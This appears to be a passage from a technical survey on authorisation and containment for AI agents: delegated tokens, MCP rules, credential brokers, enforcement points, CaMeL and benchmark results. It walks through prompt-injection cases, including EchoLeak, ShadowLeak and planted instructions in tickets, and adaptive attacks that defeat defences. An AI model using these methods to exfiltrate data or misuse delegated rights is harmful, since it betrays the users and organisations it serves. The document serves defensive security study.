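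A call that only reads the user's own data has a weight of 1, while an irreversible payment has a weight of 27. The main results with Claude Sonnet 5 making the decisions were:

| Method | Leakage | Needed calls allowed | Tasks completed without and with the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of the tools each task needs | 36% | 100% | Not reported |
| Progent | 10% | 90% | 87.6% and 87.6% |
| Permission Assistant, which predicts what the user would permit | 8% | 96% | 85.6% and 74.2% |
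| AC4A, which writes one policy per task | 11% | 72% | 85.6% and 50.5% |
| Exact tools and values, taken from the benchmark's answers | 0.2% | 91% | Not reported |

As the first row shows, choosing tools without restricting their use leaves 36% of the weighted excess, even with a perfect list of the tools for each task. MiniScope would probably leave at least as much, because a scope usually covers several tools. The last row depends on knowing the answers in advance, so no real system could match it reliably, but it shows how much of the remaining excess the tasks didn't require.

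Progent and AC4A left almost the same amount of excess permission, but an agent with Progent completed 37 percentage points more tasks. Refusing one essential call can make a task fail, so the share of needed calls a system allows poorly predicts how useful it is. Progent's revisions to its rules reduced leakage, which rose from 10% to 16% when the researchers froze the rules at the first version.

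Progent's rules were still loose in places. One AgentDojo task asks the agent to raise a monthly rent payment from 1,100 to 1,200. Progent allowed that change but would also have allowed a rent of 12,000, zero or 0.01. Sharma and colleagues used the benchmark's own checks to confirm 27% of their labels for needed and unneeded calls. The other labels depend on the rules they used to generate the calls, so small differences between systems mean little.

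MiniScope and Progent both treat the user's request as trustworthy and rely on somebody to approve new permissions. This would also be a problem for the shop, because the support assistant's requests come from customers, any of whom could be an attacker, and a customer can't approve the assistant's access to the order database. The shop would have to derive the permissions from its own description of each kind of ticket and have an employee approve any exceptions.

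### When the needed permissions are enough to cause harm

Narrow permissions reliably block requests that fall outside them. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) describes an experiment that recorded the requests agents made after reading malicious text, then replayed those requests under different credentials. The system carried out 1,649 requests outside the agent's task with broad credentials, and none with any of three kinds of narrow credential. This result is expected from a working permission system, but it confirms that the protection doesn't depend on the model's behaviour.

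The result does not cover harmful requests inside the permitted scope. If the job needs a harmful action h, then h is in N and every grant that lets the program finish the job includes it, so a program with zero excess privilege can still be dangerous.

The limits of narrow permissions are clearest when a service sends email. Even if the shop restricts its assistant to one customer's order and the email address on that order, the assistant can still promise a refund the shop doesn't owe or include a staff note the customer shouldn't see. If a thief has taken over the customer's mailbox, the assistant will send the thief the delivery details even though every permission is working correctly. Alhindi gives a similar example from a team that pays suppliers, where the approval agent can approve a false invoice because approving invoices is its job.

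More detailed permissions help only if someone can state in advance the difference between a good call and a bad one. In the rent example, the right amount is in the landlord's notice, so a rule can specify it. But no short rule describes every acceptable answer to a customer's question.

The shop can also reduce N by changing the assistant's job. If the assistant only drafts replies and a member of staff sends them, the shop can remove the assistant's permission to send email. At 10,000 tickets a month and 30 seconds per draft, reading the drafts would take about 83 hours of staff time a month.

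## Should an AI act under its own identity or the user's?

A service account has the same permissions no matter who is using the service. Suppose the online shop gives its employees an assistant connected to the salary database. Tom, who works in the warehouse, may look up only his own salary, while Maria, who runs payroll, may look up and change everyone's. If the shop restricts the assistant's account enough to make the assistant safe for Tom, Maria won't be able to use it for her work.

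The assistant could use its own identity for every user, use the requesting user's identity, or present a token that names both.

### Three designs

When the assistant has its own identity, it logs in to the database as "staff-assistant", whoever is asking. This design works best when there is no user. For example, the shop's nightly job sends delivery notices when no employee is signed in. If it ran under the identity of the engineer who set it up, it would have all of that engineer's rights and would stop working when the engineer left. The customer-support assistant also needs its own identity, at least for customers who write by email and never sign in.

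When an assistant queries a database under its own identity, the database has no record of which user each query is for. If users have different rights, the assistant's own code has to check what each of them may see. A gap in that check makes the assistant a confused deputy, meaning it can use its own access to show users data they aren't allowed to see.

If the assistant borrows the user's identity, the database treats each request as Tom's or Maria's own. *RFC 8693*, a 2020 internet standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, calls this impersonation. The database already has rules for every employee, so the shop doesn't have to write separate rules for the assistant. Similarly, Microsoft says that Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in its office software, accesses only data that the individual user has permission to access.

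When an assistant acts as Maria to answer her question, it also gets her right to change salaries. The database's log then shows Maria's name for anything the assistant does, including things she never asked for. An issuer can limit impersonation to certain actions, a short time or a single use. That would solve the problem of excess rights, but the log would still show Maria's name for the assistant's actions.

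With delegation, the token names Maria as the user and the assistant as the program acting for her. The database can check both sets of rights and record both names. This takes more work because the shop's token issuer must be able to make such tokens, and the database, or a service in front of it, must be able to interpret them.

Delegation can also cover a user who is away, as when Maria asks the assistant to watch for unusual overtime claims overnight. Jones and colleagues allow the issuer to provide a refresh token in such cases, but the assistant can then act for Maria long after she has gone home.

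### The salary request under each design

Under delegation, the database should allow an action a only if

a ∈ U ∩ A ∩ S

Here U is the set of actions the user may take, A is the set the agent may take, and S is the scope that the user has delegated. For example, Maria may read and change every salary, the assistant may only read them, and the scope covers reading. The designs then give these results:

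| Request | Assistant's own identity | User's identity, borrowed whole | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tom asks for his own salary | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Tom asks for the director's salary | Allowed | Refused | Refused |
| Maria asks for the director's salary | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Maria asks a question, and the assistant tries to change a salary | Refused | Allowed | Refused |
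| Name in the log when Maria asks | staff-assistant | Maria | Both |

The table covers the case where the assistant's code makes no checks of its own. In that case, only delegation gives the right result for all four requests.

The database has to check all three sets. If it checked only a scope such as "salaries.read", Tom could read the director's salary, because the scope doesn't specify whose salary it covers.

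The agent's rights should also serve only as an upper limit on what it can do for a user. If the database accepts the assistant's own token without a user, a hijacked assistant can leave Tom out of the request and read every salary. The shop can prevent this by refusing any request from the assistant that doesn't name a user, and by giving scheduled jobs a separate account. Those jobs have no user whose rights can be checked, so the account's own rights have to be as narrow as possible.

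### How token exchange works

RFC 8693 defines a way for a program to trade one token for another. When Maria uses the assistant, the exchange could go as follows:

1. At 09:00, Maria signs in. The assistant receives a token with Maria as its subject and the assistant as its audience. The salary database would reject this token because it is meant for a different service.
2. At 09:05, Maria asks what the warehouse manager earns, and the model requests the salary-lookup tool. The assistant's code sends the authorisation server Maria's token (the subject token) and a token of its own (the actor token). It asks for permission to read salaries in the salary database.
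3. The server checks both tokens and decides whether the assistant may act for Maria. Her token may include a may_act field, which identifies a program that is allowed to do so.
4. The server issues a new token for the salary database.
5. The code presents the new token to the database, which checks it and decides whether to allow the request.

The new token might contain these fields:

| Field | Example value | Meaning |
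|---|---|---|
| iss | shop-login | The issuer |
| sub | maria | The user whose rights the assistant is using |
| act | sub: staff-assistant | The agent acting for her |
| aud | salary-database | The only service that should accept the token |
| scope | salaries.read | The actions Maria has delegated |
| exp | 09:10 | The time of expiry |

Several parts of the standard are optional. If a program leaves out the actor token, the result can only be impersonation. Even when the program sends both tokens, the server may issue a token that doesn't name the agent. A server may also accept exchanges from programs that haven't authenticated, which would let anyone who stole Maria's token trade it for others. A product can therefore support RFC 8693 without providing delegation, so a buyer has to check whether the product's tokens contain the act field.

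*OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), a proposal to the IETF, points out that existing standards also don't specify how to represent the acting agent across different kinds of token, so companies rely on their own conventions. Under the proposal, client_id would always identify the registered application, sub would identify the person who authorised the action, and the sub inside act would identify the agent that carries it out.

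### Why MCP servers may not pass tokens on

Developers can be tempted to skip the extra step of exchanging a token. Suppose the assistant reaches the shop's payroll software through an MCP server, a program that offers tools to AI applications. The assistant sends the server a token, and the server could forward it to the payroll software without exchanging it.

The current version of the Model Context Protocol, dated 28 July 2026, forbids this practice, known as token passthrough. Under its *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026), a server must accept only tokens issued for its own use and must not pass a client's token to another service. To call another service, the server must use a separate token from that service's authorisation server. The protocol's *Security Considerations* page contains the same ban.

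The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* gives several reasons against forwarding tokens. Forwarding works only if the payroll software accepts a token meant for a different service, which defeats the audience check. Someone who steals the token from one service can then use it at the others. Clients may be able to bypass the MCP server's limits on the rate or content of requests by going directly to the payroll software. The payroll software's logs may show the wrong program as the source of a request, which makes an incident harder to investigate.

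Developers have objected that the ban doesn't give them a workable alternative. peteski22 (2025) complained in *mcps identity crisis when security theatre meets enterprise reality* that the June 2025 version forbade passthrough but gave servers no standard way to authenticate to the next service, so even official implementations couldn't follow the advice. The current rules allow the server to act as an OAuth client and get its own token, but they don't require that token to name the user. A server could obey the ban by using one powerful account for everyone, which would bring back the problem with Tom and the director's salary.

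Token exchange is a better replacement when the payroll software's issuer supports it. Jones and colleagues describe almost the same situation in their main example, where a service receives a user's token and trades it for one that works at a service behind it.

Users can also approve one program and unknowingly give another access. Some MCP servers use a single client ID at an outside service for all the applications that connect to them. If the outside service has a record that a user approved that ID, it may skip the approval screen when a malicious application connects. The rules require these servers to ask for the user's consent for each newly registered application.

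Permissions can build up even when everyone follows the rules. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), a client that lacks a scope should normally request a new token with its earlier scopes plus the missing one. This saves the user from approving the same access repeatedly, but an assistant that needed to change one file in the morning may still be able to change files in the afternoon.

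The rules also matter only where developers apply them. Authorisation is optional in MCP, and servers that run on the user's own computer usually take their credentials from their environment instead. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a study by Zhou and colleagues of 7,973 remote MCP servers in live use, which found that more than 40% offered tools with no authentication. The researchers tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one authentication flaw in every one.

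### EchoLeak and the victim's own rights

Delegation prevents a user from using rights they don't have, but an outsider's text can still cause the assistant to use the rights of the person working with it.

EchoLeak was a flaw of this kind in Microsoft 365 Copilot. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes an attacker who could email an employee but had no access to Copilot or the company's files. When the employee later asked Copilot an ordinary work question, Copilot could retrieve the email along with other material and follow instructions hidden in the email. It then put confidential data into its answer in a form that made the employee's software send the data to the attacker, without the employee clicking on anything.

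The security company Aim Security built a working demonstration of the flaw and reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May, and the details became public on 11 June. Microsoft knew of no attack on a customer. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft rated the severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it at 7.5.

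Copilot read only what the employee was allowed to read. A token that named both the employee and Copilot would have made little difference, because Copilot was also allowed to read the files, and reading them was within the scope of a request to find information. A narrower scope could have helped with some requests. For a request to summarize recent emails, a scope limited to email would have protected the company's other files, but a request to find everything about a project would have needed those files too.

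Surapani and colleagues explain the problem by distinguishing a record of who passed authority to whom from a record of where each piece of information came from. A delegation token contains only the first. An inbox belongs in both records because the agent needs permission to read it and strangers can put instructions in it. Aim Security's researchers made a similar point, quoted in TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*, that an "underprivileged email" should not be able to relate to privileged data.

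Reddy and Gujral mention reports that Microsoft added options to stop Copilot from using outside emails in some contexts. This restores a boundary between strangers and internal files, but Copilot may then miss relevant information that a customer or supplier sent.

Researchers found a similar flaw, ShadowLeak, that affected ChatGPT's Deep Research tool when a user had connected it to Gmail. Data leaked from the servers running the agent rather than from the user's computer, so an employer monitoring its own machines might have seen nothing. OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August 2025, and there was no evidence of a public campaign against users.

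### Chains of agents

An assistant may pass part of a job to another agent, which may pass part of it to a third. Each agent should receive no more authority than the one before it had:

Cₙ₊₁ ⊆ Cₙ

Here Cₙ is the authority at step n. Suppose Maria asks the staff assistant for a chart of last month's warehouse pay:

| Step | Who has the authority | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Maria | Reading and changing every salary record |
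| 1 | Staff assistant | Reading every salary record |
| 2 | Payroll agent | Reading last month's warehouse records |
| 3 | Charting agent | Reading one table of totals |

If an attacker takes over the charting agent, they can read one table of totals. If all three agents shared the staff assistant's token, the attacker could read every salary.

Under RFC 8693, a token can record this chain by nesting act fields. The outermost field identifies the current agent, and those inside it identify the earlier ones. But a service that receives the token must base its access decision only on the current agent and the token's top-level fields. The earlier agents are listed only for information. For example, if the shop discovers that the payroll agent is compromised, the service holding the totals is not supposed to refuse the charting agent's token just because the payroll agent appears in its history.

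The authorisation server therefore has to enforce the narrowing when it issues each token. The standard allows it to issue a narrower token but doesn't require it to. A careless request can also widen access, because the scopes in a request apply to every service it lists. If an agent requests one token to read payroll records and write charts, it is also requesting permission to write payroll records and read charts, so it should request a separate token for each service.

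Revoking Maria's token doesn't necessarily revoke the tokens the agents derived from it, because an exchange doesn't tie the new token to the old one. Each exchange can also extend access, as with the pod's token earlier. With one-hour tokens, the charting agent could keep its access for almost three hours after Maria's token expires. A server can prevent this extension by never issuing a token that expires later than the one it came from.

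Dantuluri and Sundi point to two other kinds of token, macaroons and Biscuit, that suit chains better in one respect. Any holder can add restrictions to one of these tokens, but nobody can widen the access it gives. The payroll agent could limit its token to one table before passing it on.

Chains can also branch and merge. If the charting agent is working for both Maria and Tom, it should keep their grants separate. Combining them would let it use Maria's access to salaries in a chart for Tom.

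### What current multi-agent systems lack

In a gap analysis dated 31 August 2026, Dantuluri and Sundi assume that an attacker fully controls the model's output and ask whether the rest of the system still confines the agent. They derive eight requirements and compare the default settings of four systems: the agent-building frameworks LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, and MCP's July 2026 authorisation rules.

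LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen met none of the requirements. MCP did somewhat better:

| Requirement | MCP |
|---|---|
| Trace each agent's authority to a person's approval | Partly |
| Ensure that each delegation can only narrow authority | No |
| Bind each credential to its holder | Partly |
| Issue short-lived credentials | Yes |
| Replace keys and secrets automatically | Partly |
| Apply revocation promptly everywhere | Partly |
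| Keep a complete record that reveals tampering | No |
| Make authorisation decisions outside the model | Partly |

The evidence behind these ratings varies. Dantuluri and Sundi ran LangGraph with a script in place of the model, inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen, and relied on MCP's written rules. Their finding about LangGraph agrees with Mellafe Zuvic's separate audit. The frameworks aren't presented as authorisation systems, so the result shows what developers still have to add.

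The MCP ratings are less certain. A second table in the same paper lists MCP as having no support for replacing keys or spreading revocation, and partial support for record-keeping. The "yes" for short-lived credentials also overstates MCP's support, because its rules only recommend them. In both tables, MCP has no rule for narrowing authority from one agent to the next.

Dantuluri and Sundi also compared nine standards and token designs, including MCP's rules, and found that none met all eight requirements. For example, token exchange records who is acting for whom but doesn't bind a token to its holder. They argue that the necessary parts exist but nobody has combined them in a standard for agents that delegate to other agents.

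Their own test program combines several of them and also issues a narrower token at each step; this is the same program that rejected stolen holder-bound tokens. In 2,000 random scenarios with 8,100 possible actions, a compromised sub-agent could take 1.5 actions on average. When agents shared one broad bearer token, the sub-agent could take all 8,100.

The size of that difference depends on the scenarios, since a larger simulated company would have increased it. The more useful result is that the sub-agent's reach depended on its task and not on the company's size. Each check took about 2.6 microseconds on a laptop, so speed is unlikely to be an obstacle, though a company would still have to run and maintain the system. The tests did not include a live model, and Dantuluri and Sundi have not yet built the program into any of the frameworks they studied.

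A system like this would still have let Copilot read the project files during EchoLeak if its task had included reading them.

### Tying authority to the original request

Gallo proposes a stricter rule called Proof-of-Continuity. Each step must carry evidence that the previous step caused it and may use only authority that came with the original request. Gallo proves that, under these conditions, no later step can use a privilege that the original request lacked.

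The salary database shows why the request matters. Suppose a system has all three of these properties:

- The database's decision doesn't depend on which request led to the action.
- The assistant has its own right to read every salary, in addition to the rights that come with each request.
- Nobody can use the assistant to exercise rights they lack.

The database checks the assistant's permission to read the director's salary, so it has to make the same decision whether Maria or Tom asks. It allows Maria's lookup, and therefore Tom gets the salary too. This means the three properties can't all hold at once. Gallo gives up the first property because services often need rights of their own and confused deputies are unsafe.

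Under Proof-of-Continuity, Tom's request would carry only the right to see his own salary, and the assistant couldn't add its own rights to it. Gallo also considers an agent asked to summarise a document that contains hidden instructions to delete files. If the request carries only the right to summarise that document, the deletion fails.

EchoLeak is a harder test. The chain begins with the employee, so the employee's request determines what Copilot may read. If that request covers the project files, Copilot may read them even when a stranger's email prompted it to. Sending the data to the attacker should still fail, because the employee never authorised it. But the employee's own software sent the data while displaying Copilot's answer, so the system would have blocked the transfer only if it required permission to display that content.

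Someone also has to decide which rights each request carries. Maria can ask for "the usual figures" without listing the tables involved, so the system has to guess, and a guess that is too broad gives an attacker more rights to misuse. When a request passes between services that describe permissions differently, someone has to translate them, and Gallo's guarantee depends on a correct translation.

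Gallo's paper doesn't include a working system. It leaves open how to produce the evidence linking each step to the one before it, and what should happen to a chain when somebody revokes its authority. The model also covers only chains in a straight line, while real agents often split a task and combine the results.

The most serious gap is that an agent can start a new chain with its own rights. A planted email might cause the staff assistant to begin a "routine salary audit". If the system recorded the audit as started by the assistant, the assistant could use every right it had, and each later step would pass the test. Gallo leaves telling such cases apart to future work. The shop can avoid the problem in its salary database by giving the assistant no rights there except when it acts for a signed-in employee. An audit that the assistant started by itself would then have no access to salaries,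 but the email could still cause the assistant to misuse Maria's rights while she was using it.

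## Can a misuse be stopped when the credential is valid?

If a planted email misleads the staff assistant while Maria is using it, the salary database receives a genuine token and a request that both Maria and the assistant are allowed to make. The credential gives no reason to refuse, so a control can stop the request only by judging it in context. Siu and colleagues divide that judgment into four questions. Is the agent pursuing a goal the user authorised? Does this action serve that goal? Did the instruction come from an authorised source? Is the data going only where it is allowed to go?

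### Checking each call outside the model

A policy enforcement point can answer these questions by comparing each proposed call with facts from other systems. It shouldn't rely on the model that proposed the call, because text that persuades the model to request a transfer can also persuade it that the transfer is authorised. Podala Narasimha states the rule as "the model is not a security boundary".

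*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) tested this separation with two small open-weight models. Planted instructions led the larger model to propose the attacker's call in 84% of attack runs, but the strictest enforcement point let only 7.7% of the attacks succeed. The enforcement point would apply the same limits to a stronger model.

Those limits have to be specific. Aljumaily and colleagues compared four enforcement points on 33 variations of their attacks, some of which added an extra recipient to a list or used an address that resembled an approved one. A list of permitted tools would have admitted 27 of them. Simple checks on the values in each call would have admitted 18, and more careful checks would have admitted 6. The strictest of the four, which tied each permission to the current task, would have admitted one.

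### One email, from proposal to log

Suppose a ticket about a late parcel contains planted text that tells the online shop's support assistant to send the delivery details to a stranger. An enforcement point could handle the reply as follows:

1. The model proposes an email to the stranger's address, containing the delivery details.
2. The application adds facts that the model can't change, such as the assistant's service identity and the ticket it is working on. The enforcement point looks up the email address on the order.
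3. The shop's policy allows order details to go only to that address. The two addresses differ, so the enforcement point refuses the call.
4. It writes a log entry and tells the model to use the address on the order.
5. The model proposes the email again with the right address, and the enforcement point allows it.

The log entry for the first attempt might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
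| Time | 10:14:07 |
| Service identity | support-assistant |
| Task | Reply to ticket 412 |
| User | The customer who opened the ticket |
| Proposed action | Send an email |
| Recipient | An address found only in the ticket's text |
| Data | Delivery details from the order database |
| Decision | Refused: the recipient is not the address on the order |

The suggestion in the fourth step keeps the refusal from ending the task. Ma and Schmid (2026), in *SecureClaw*, found that such suggestions raised the share of completed tasks from 70% to 86% in a sample of 50, without letting any attack succeed. An enforcement point can also hide a tool from the agent or turn a doubtful call into a draft for review, as the server described in *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) can.

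An approval is worthless if a hijacked application can change the recipient before the email goes out. SecureClaw prevents this by computing a short code from the whole request:

h = HMAC(k, ρ)

Here ρ contains the action, the caller, the session, the values in the call and details such as the recipient. HMAC is a function whose result nobody can feasibly forge without the secret key k, which the agent doesn't have. Only a separate program, the executor, can contact the mail service. Before carrying out a request, it recomputes h from that request and proceeds only if the result matches a recent, unused approval.

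When Ma and Schmid attacked this mechanism directly, the executor rejected all 25 manipulated requests and accepted all four genuine ones. The policy check took about 15 milliseconds, while a language model typically takes 500 to 2,000 milliseconds to respond.

### Credential brokers

An agent that can't contact the mail service directly has no use for the service's key. So the shop can give the key to a credential broker, a program that stores credentials and supplies them only for approved calls. Some brokers add the credential to the outgoing call themselves, as MiniScope does. In Podala Narasimha's similar design for Kubernetes, tool servers hold the credentials, and the agent can reach the cluster's control plane over the network only through those servers.

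Other brokers give the agent a short-lived token. In *Your AI Agent Is an Easily Confused Deputy*, Hartman describes an agent that reads performance figures, queries a database, opens a ticket and sends a message. Without a broker, it would hold credentials for all four services at once. The broker instead gives it a 60-second token that only lets it read the figures, and the agent has to make another request before it can query the database.

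If planted text misleads the agent during that minute, the agent has only one narrow token. But it can make any call within the token's scope without the broker seeing it, and it can request the next token for a bad purpose. A broker that adds the credential to each call, instead of giving the agent a token, can inspect every call.

A broker's main risk is that it collects many credentials in one place. LiteLLM, a program that routes requests to AI providers, stored API keys for many of them. Hartman reports that attackers compromised it in March 2026 and stole credentials, affecting an estimated 500,000 corporate identities.

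In an IETF draft, Hartman proposes splitting the broker into one part that approves requests but has no credentials and another that issues tokens but can't approve anything. This helps, but an attacker who takes over the issuing part won't need an approval if that part stores keys that work by themselves. An attacker who takes over the approving part could approve requests from an agent they also control. The issuing part would be a less valuable target if it obtained short-lived credentials through workload identity federation instead of storing keys. Hartman reports no tests of the design.

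### Tracking where data came from

In the email example, the enforcement point could find the stranger's address by searching the ticket. That won't always work, because a model may reword or combine what it reads. CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, instead records the origin of every value as a program runs. It builds on Willison's earlier proposal to divide the work between two models.

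Suppose Maria asks the staff assistant to send Tom the delivery date from the courier's latest email. CaMeL would work roughly as follows:

1. A privileged model reads Maria's request and the descriptions of the tools, but not the email. It writes a short program:

```
message = latest_email(sender="courier")
date = extract(message, "delivery date")
send_email(to="tom", body=date)
```

2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and stores the email under the name "message".
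3. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the email and extracts the date.
4. The interpreter labels the date as coming from the courier's email.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against the shop's policies.

An instruction in the email to send salary records to a stranger may mislead the quarantined model. But that model can only return text, which goes to Tom in place of the date. The program has no step that reads salaries, and the email can't add one.

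A fixed program gives less protection if Maria asks the assistant to send the date to whoever the email names, because an attacker can then choose the recipient without changing the program. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) explains that CaMeL's policies block such an altered address. For example, a policy could require that every recipient come from Maria or the staff directory, though this would also block genuine new recipients.

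CaMeL has other gaps. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that CaMeL trusts the user's initial request, which is dangerous if the user has pasted in a stranger's text. CaMeL's designers also showed that private data can leak indirectly, for example through an error that an attacker triggers. *CaMeLoT* (2026) adds that CaMeL has no natural way to express a rule about a whole run, such as that every refund must eventually lead to a confirmation email.

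### From AgentDojo to harder tests

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports that in CaMeL's first results on AgentDojo, it completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. No attack of the kind CaMeL was designed to stop succeeded, but it used about 2.8 times as many tokens.

Turning on CaMeL's policies can reduce task completion much more. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that with policies, CaMeL completed 37.5% of AgentDojo's banking tasks, about half its rate without them. Without policies, some attacks succeeded. A later system, Randori, completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did without policies and resisted all but 2 of 1,296 attacks.

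AgentDojo also suits systems that plan everything in advance, since only 6 of its 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 60 tasks that all require such a change. The material in these tasks also contains helpful instructions, such as a request to log in before paying, so an agent can't safely ignore every instruction it finds. The table compares AgentDyn results for GPT-4o with SecureClaw's AgentDojo results for GPT-4o mini. DRIFT, like CaMeL, starts with a plan, but it can approve some departures from it.

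| System | Benchmark | Successful attacks, without and with the system | Harmless tasks completed, without and with the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | AgentDyn | 37.8% and 0% | 53.3% and 0% |
| Progent | AgentDyn | 37.8% and 1.7% | 53.3% and 6.7% |
| DRIFT | AgentDyn | 37.8% and 0.8% | 53.3% and 30.0% |
| SecureClaw | AgentDojo | 31.5% and 0.6% | 70.1% and 60.8% |

CaMeL's perfect security on AgentDyn means little, because an agent that completes no tasks is of no use to anyone.

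CaMeL reduces task completion less for newer models. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of agents on multi-step professional tasks. CaMeL reduced the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. The agents ran without data policies, and adding them would probably have reduced completion further.

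Peters-Gill and colleagues also found that an attack can pass between agents that each use CaMeL. They planted an instruction in a database of job applicants, then asked a team of three agents to send Julie a summary of the applicants. The first agent put the summary, including the planted text, into its request to the agent that sends messages. That agent treated the whole request as trustworthy and also emailed the summary to an outsider. Sending instructions and data separately stopped every attack of this kind in their tests. However, GPT-5.5 resisted all the attacks even without CaMeL, so these tests can't show how much protection CaMeL adds for the strongest models.

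PACE judges each call immediately before it runs, rather than following a fixed plan. It checks where the call's values came from and what the user's request authorizes. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *PACE* that it had the lowest rate of successful attacks in 62 of 79 comparisons and reduced task completion by at most three percentage points. The version they tested could restore some calls that the origin check had blocked, so it lacks the full guarantee they proved for a stricter version.

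A fixed set of attacks can also make a defence look stronger than it is. Narisetty and colleagues describe a study in which attackers adapted their methods to 12 model-based defences and defeated most of them more than 90% of the time. Narisetty and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack on Progent, using a small open-weight model. The success rate of ordinary attacks fell from 25.8% to 4.2% with Progent, and the adaptive attack succeeded against it 2.6% of the time.

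Li and colleagues tested PACE against an adaptive attacker, who failed to reach any of 30 targets. That result favours checks outside the model, but the attack may have been weak. Progent's protection required about 15 times as many model calls and reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 45% to 27%. Narisetty and colleagues work for LaunchSafe, which builds security tools of this type.

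### Limits on where data can go

An organisation can also restrict an agent's network connections. Podala Narasimha recommends blocking all of them by default, then allowing name lookups, the gateway that checks tool calls, and a short list of outside hosts such as the model provider. The list should use host names because their IP addresses change. With these limits, the support assistant couldn't send orders to an attacker's own server even if every other check failed.

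However, many accounts can share one host name. If the shop keeps its manuals on a file-sharing site, an attacker can open an account on the same site and receive stolen data there.

Data can even leak within a single website. Zverev, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SPIDES*, consider an AI agent that uses a web browser and posts private account details in a public comment. The agent has contacted only the site it was already using. In their system, the website's owner labels each part of a page with whether its content is trustworthy and who may read it. An agent may send data that draws on parts x₁ to xₙ to a destination d only if

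d ∈ R(x₁) ∩ R(x₂) ∩ … ∩ R(xₙ)

Here R(x) is the set of permitted readers of x. If a message combines a public product name with a card number that only the customer and the shop may read, the agent can send it only to those two.

This rule alone may not stop the public comment, because the shop's website can be allowed to read the card number. A second rule covers that case by barring untrusted text from influencing a click or a form submission on a trusted site unless the user approves.

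No attack succeeded against SPIDES in tests with five leading models, even though the attacker could choose the model's output whenever the model had read untrusted text. The agents completed 67.1% to 86.1% of harmless tasks. Under the same conditions, at least 53% of attacks succeeded against SOPGuard, which restricts only the flow of data between sites.

Zverev and colleagues used 28 websites that they built and labelled themselves. In practice, website owners would have to do the labelling. SPIDES treats any unlabelled content on a trusted site as trustworthy and public, so one forgotten label could leave private data unprotected.

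### When should a person approve?

Hartman would base approval on risk. The broker would allow routine requests automatically, send a person a notification about moderately risky ones, and hold administrative or destructive ones until someone approved them with an extra proof of identity.

Approval requirements can also depend on what the agent has read. Aljumaily and colleagues simulated a fully compromised model behind their strictest enforcement point. Requiring approval for the most harmful actions added no protection, because the enforcement point already blocked them. Also requiring approval for milder actions once the agent had read untrusted text reduced the attack success rate from 23.1% to 8.7%.

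The second rule led to 0.57 approvals per ordinary task. At that rate, the shop's 10,000 tickets a month would need 5,700 approvals, which would take staff about 47 hours at 30 seconds each.

People who see many similar requests may begin to approve them by habit. The simulation gave a reviewer the following chance of catching a bad call:

0.9 × max(0.3, 1 − 0.3L) × 0.93ᵏ

L is the average number of approvals per ordinary task, and k is the number of earlier attempts or approval requests in the attack. If L is 0.57, the reviewer catches 75% of bad calls at first, but only 36% after ten earlier attempts or requests. Aljumaily and colleagues chose these values and did not observe real reviewers, so the simulation shows how habit could weaken review but does not measure how strong the effect is.

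An attentive reviewer alone isn't enough to stop misuse. With no enforcement point, a compromised model that kept requesting approval obtained a severely harmful action in every simulated run. It still did so in 92.6% of runs when the reviewer never tired, because a reviewer who misses one bad request in ten will eventually miss a severely harmful one. Automatically refusing everything after the first approval request in a task reduced the rate to 17.3%.

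The shop also has to make sure the action a person approves is the one that takes place. SecureClaw can include the person's confirmation in the executor's final check, so an agent can't show an employee one email and send another.

### What can an automated reviewer add?

A second language model can review every call without getting tired, but its accuracy varies widely between tests. In *CAITLYN* (2026), such a reviewer cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 16.8% to 0% on part of AgentDojo, but only from 33.3% to 24.2% on a newer benchmark, SafeClawBench. On a third benchmark, it wrongly flagged 9.7% of harmless tasks. At that rate, it would interrupt 970 of the shop's tickets a month.

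Smaller models that filter incoming text did worse on AgentDyn. GPT-4o completed 53.3% of harmless tasks with no filter, 10% with PIGuard and none with ProtectAI's filter. The filters couldn't reliably distinguish helpful instructions from malicious ones. *ToolFence* (2026) adds that even when a filter finds nothing suspicious in a document, the recipient of a later email is still unverified.

An automated reviewer can also be misled by the text it examines. The shop can limit the damage by letting the reviewer refuse a call or send it to a person, but never allow a call that the fixed rules forbid. In the simulation by Aljumaily and colleagues, adding text markings and a detector to the strictest enforcement point reduced the success rate of single-attempt attacks from about 4% to 0.3%. With a fully compromised model, the rate stayed at 23.1%.

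### A permitted call with the wrong purpose

Suppose a customer falsely claims that a parcel never arrived, and the support assistant proposes a £40 refund. The customer, the order and the payment card all match, and the amount is below the shop's £50 limit. The enforcement point allows the call and the broker adds the credential. Origin tracking shows that the reason for the refund came from the customer's ticket, but this is also true of genuine refunds. The money goes through the usual payment service, and an employee who reviews the request sees nothing odd.

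The shop could catch this false claim by checking the courier's records. If its policy allows such refunds only when the courier has no proof of delivery, the enforcement point can check part of the call's purpose. This works only if someone thought of the rule in advance and the courier's records are correct.

Attacks that still succeed in tests often use permitted actions. All four that got past SecureClaw on AgentDojo did. Three involved the wrong person or missing context, and one involved the wrong object. Ma and Schmid suggest that more detailed rules could address them.

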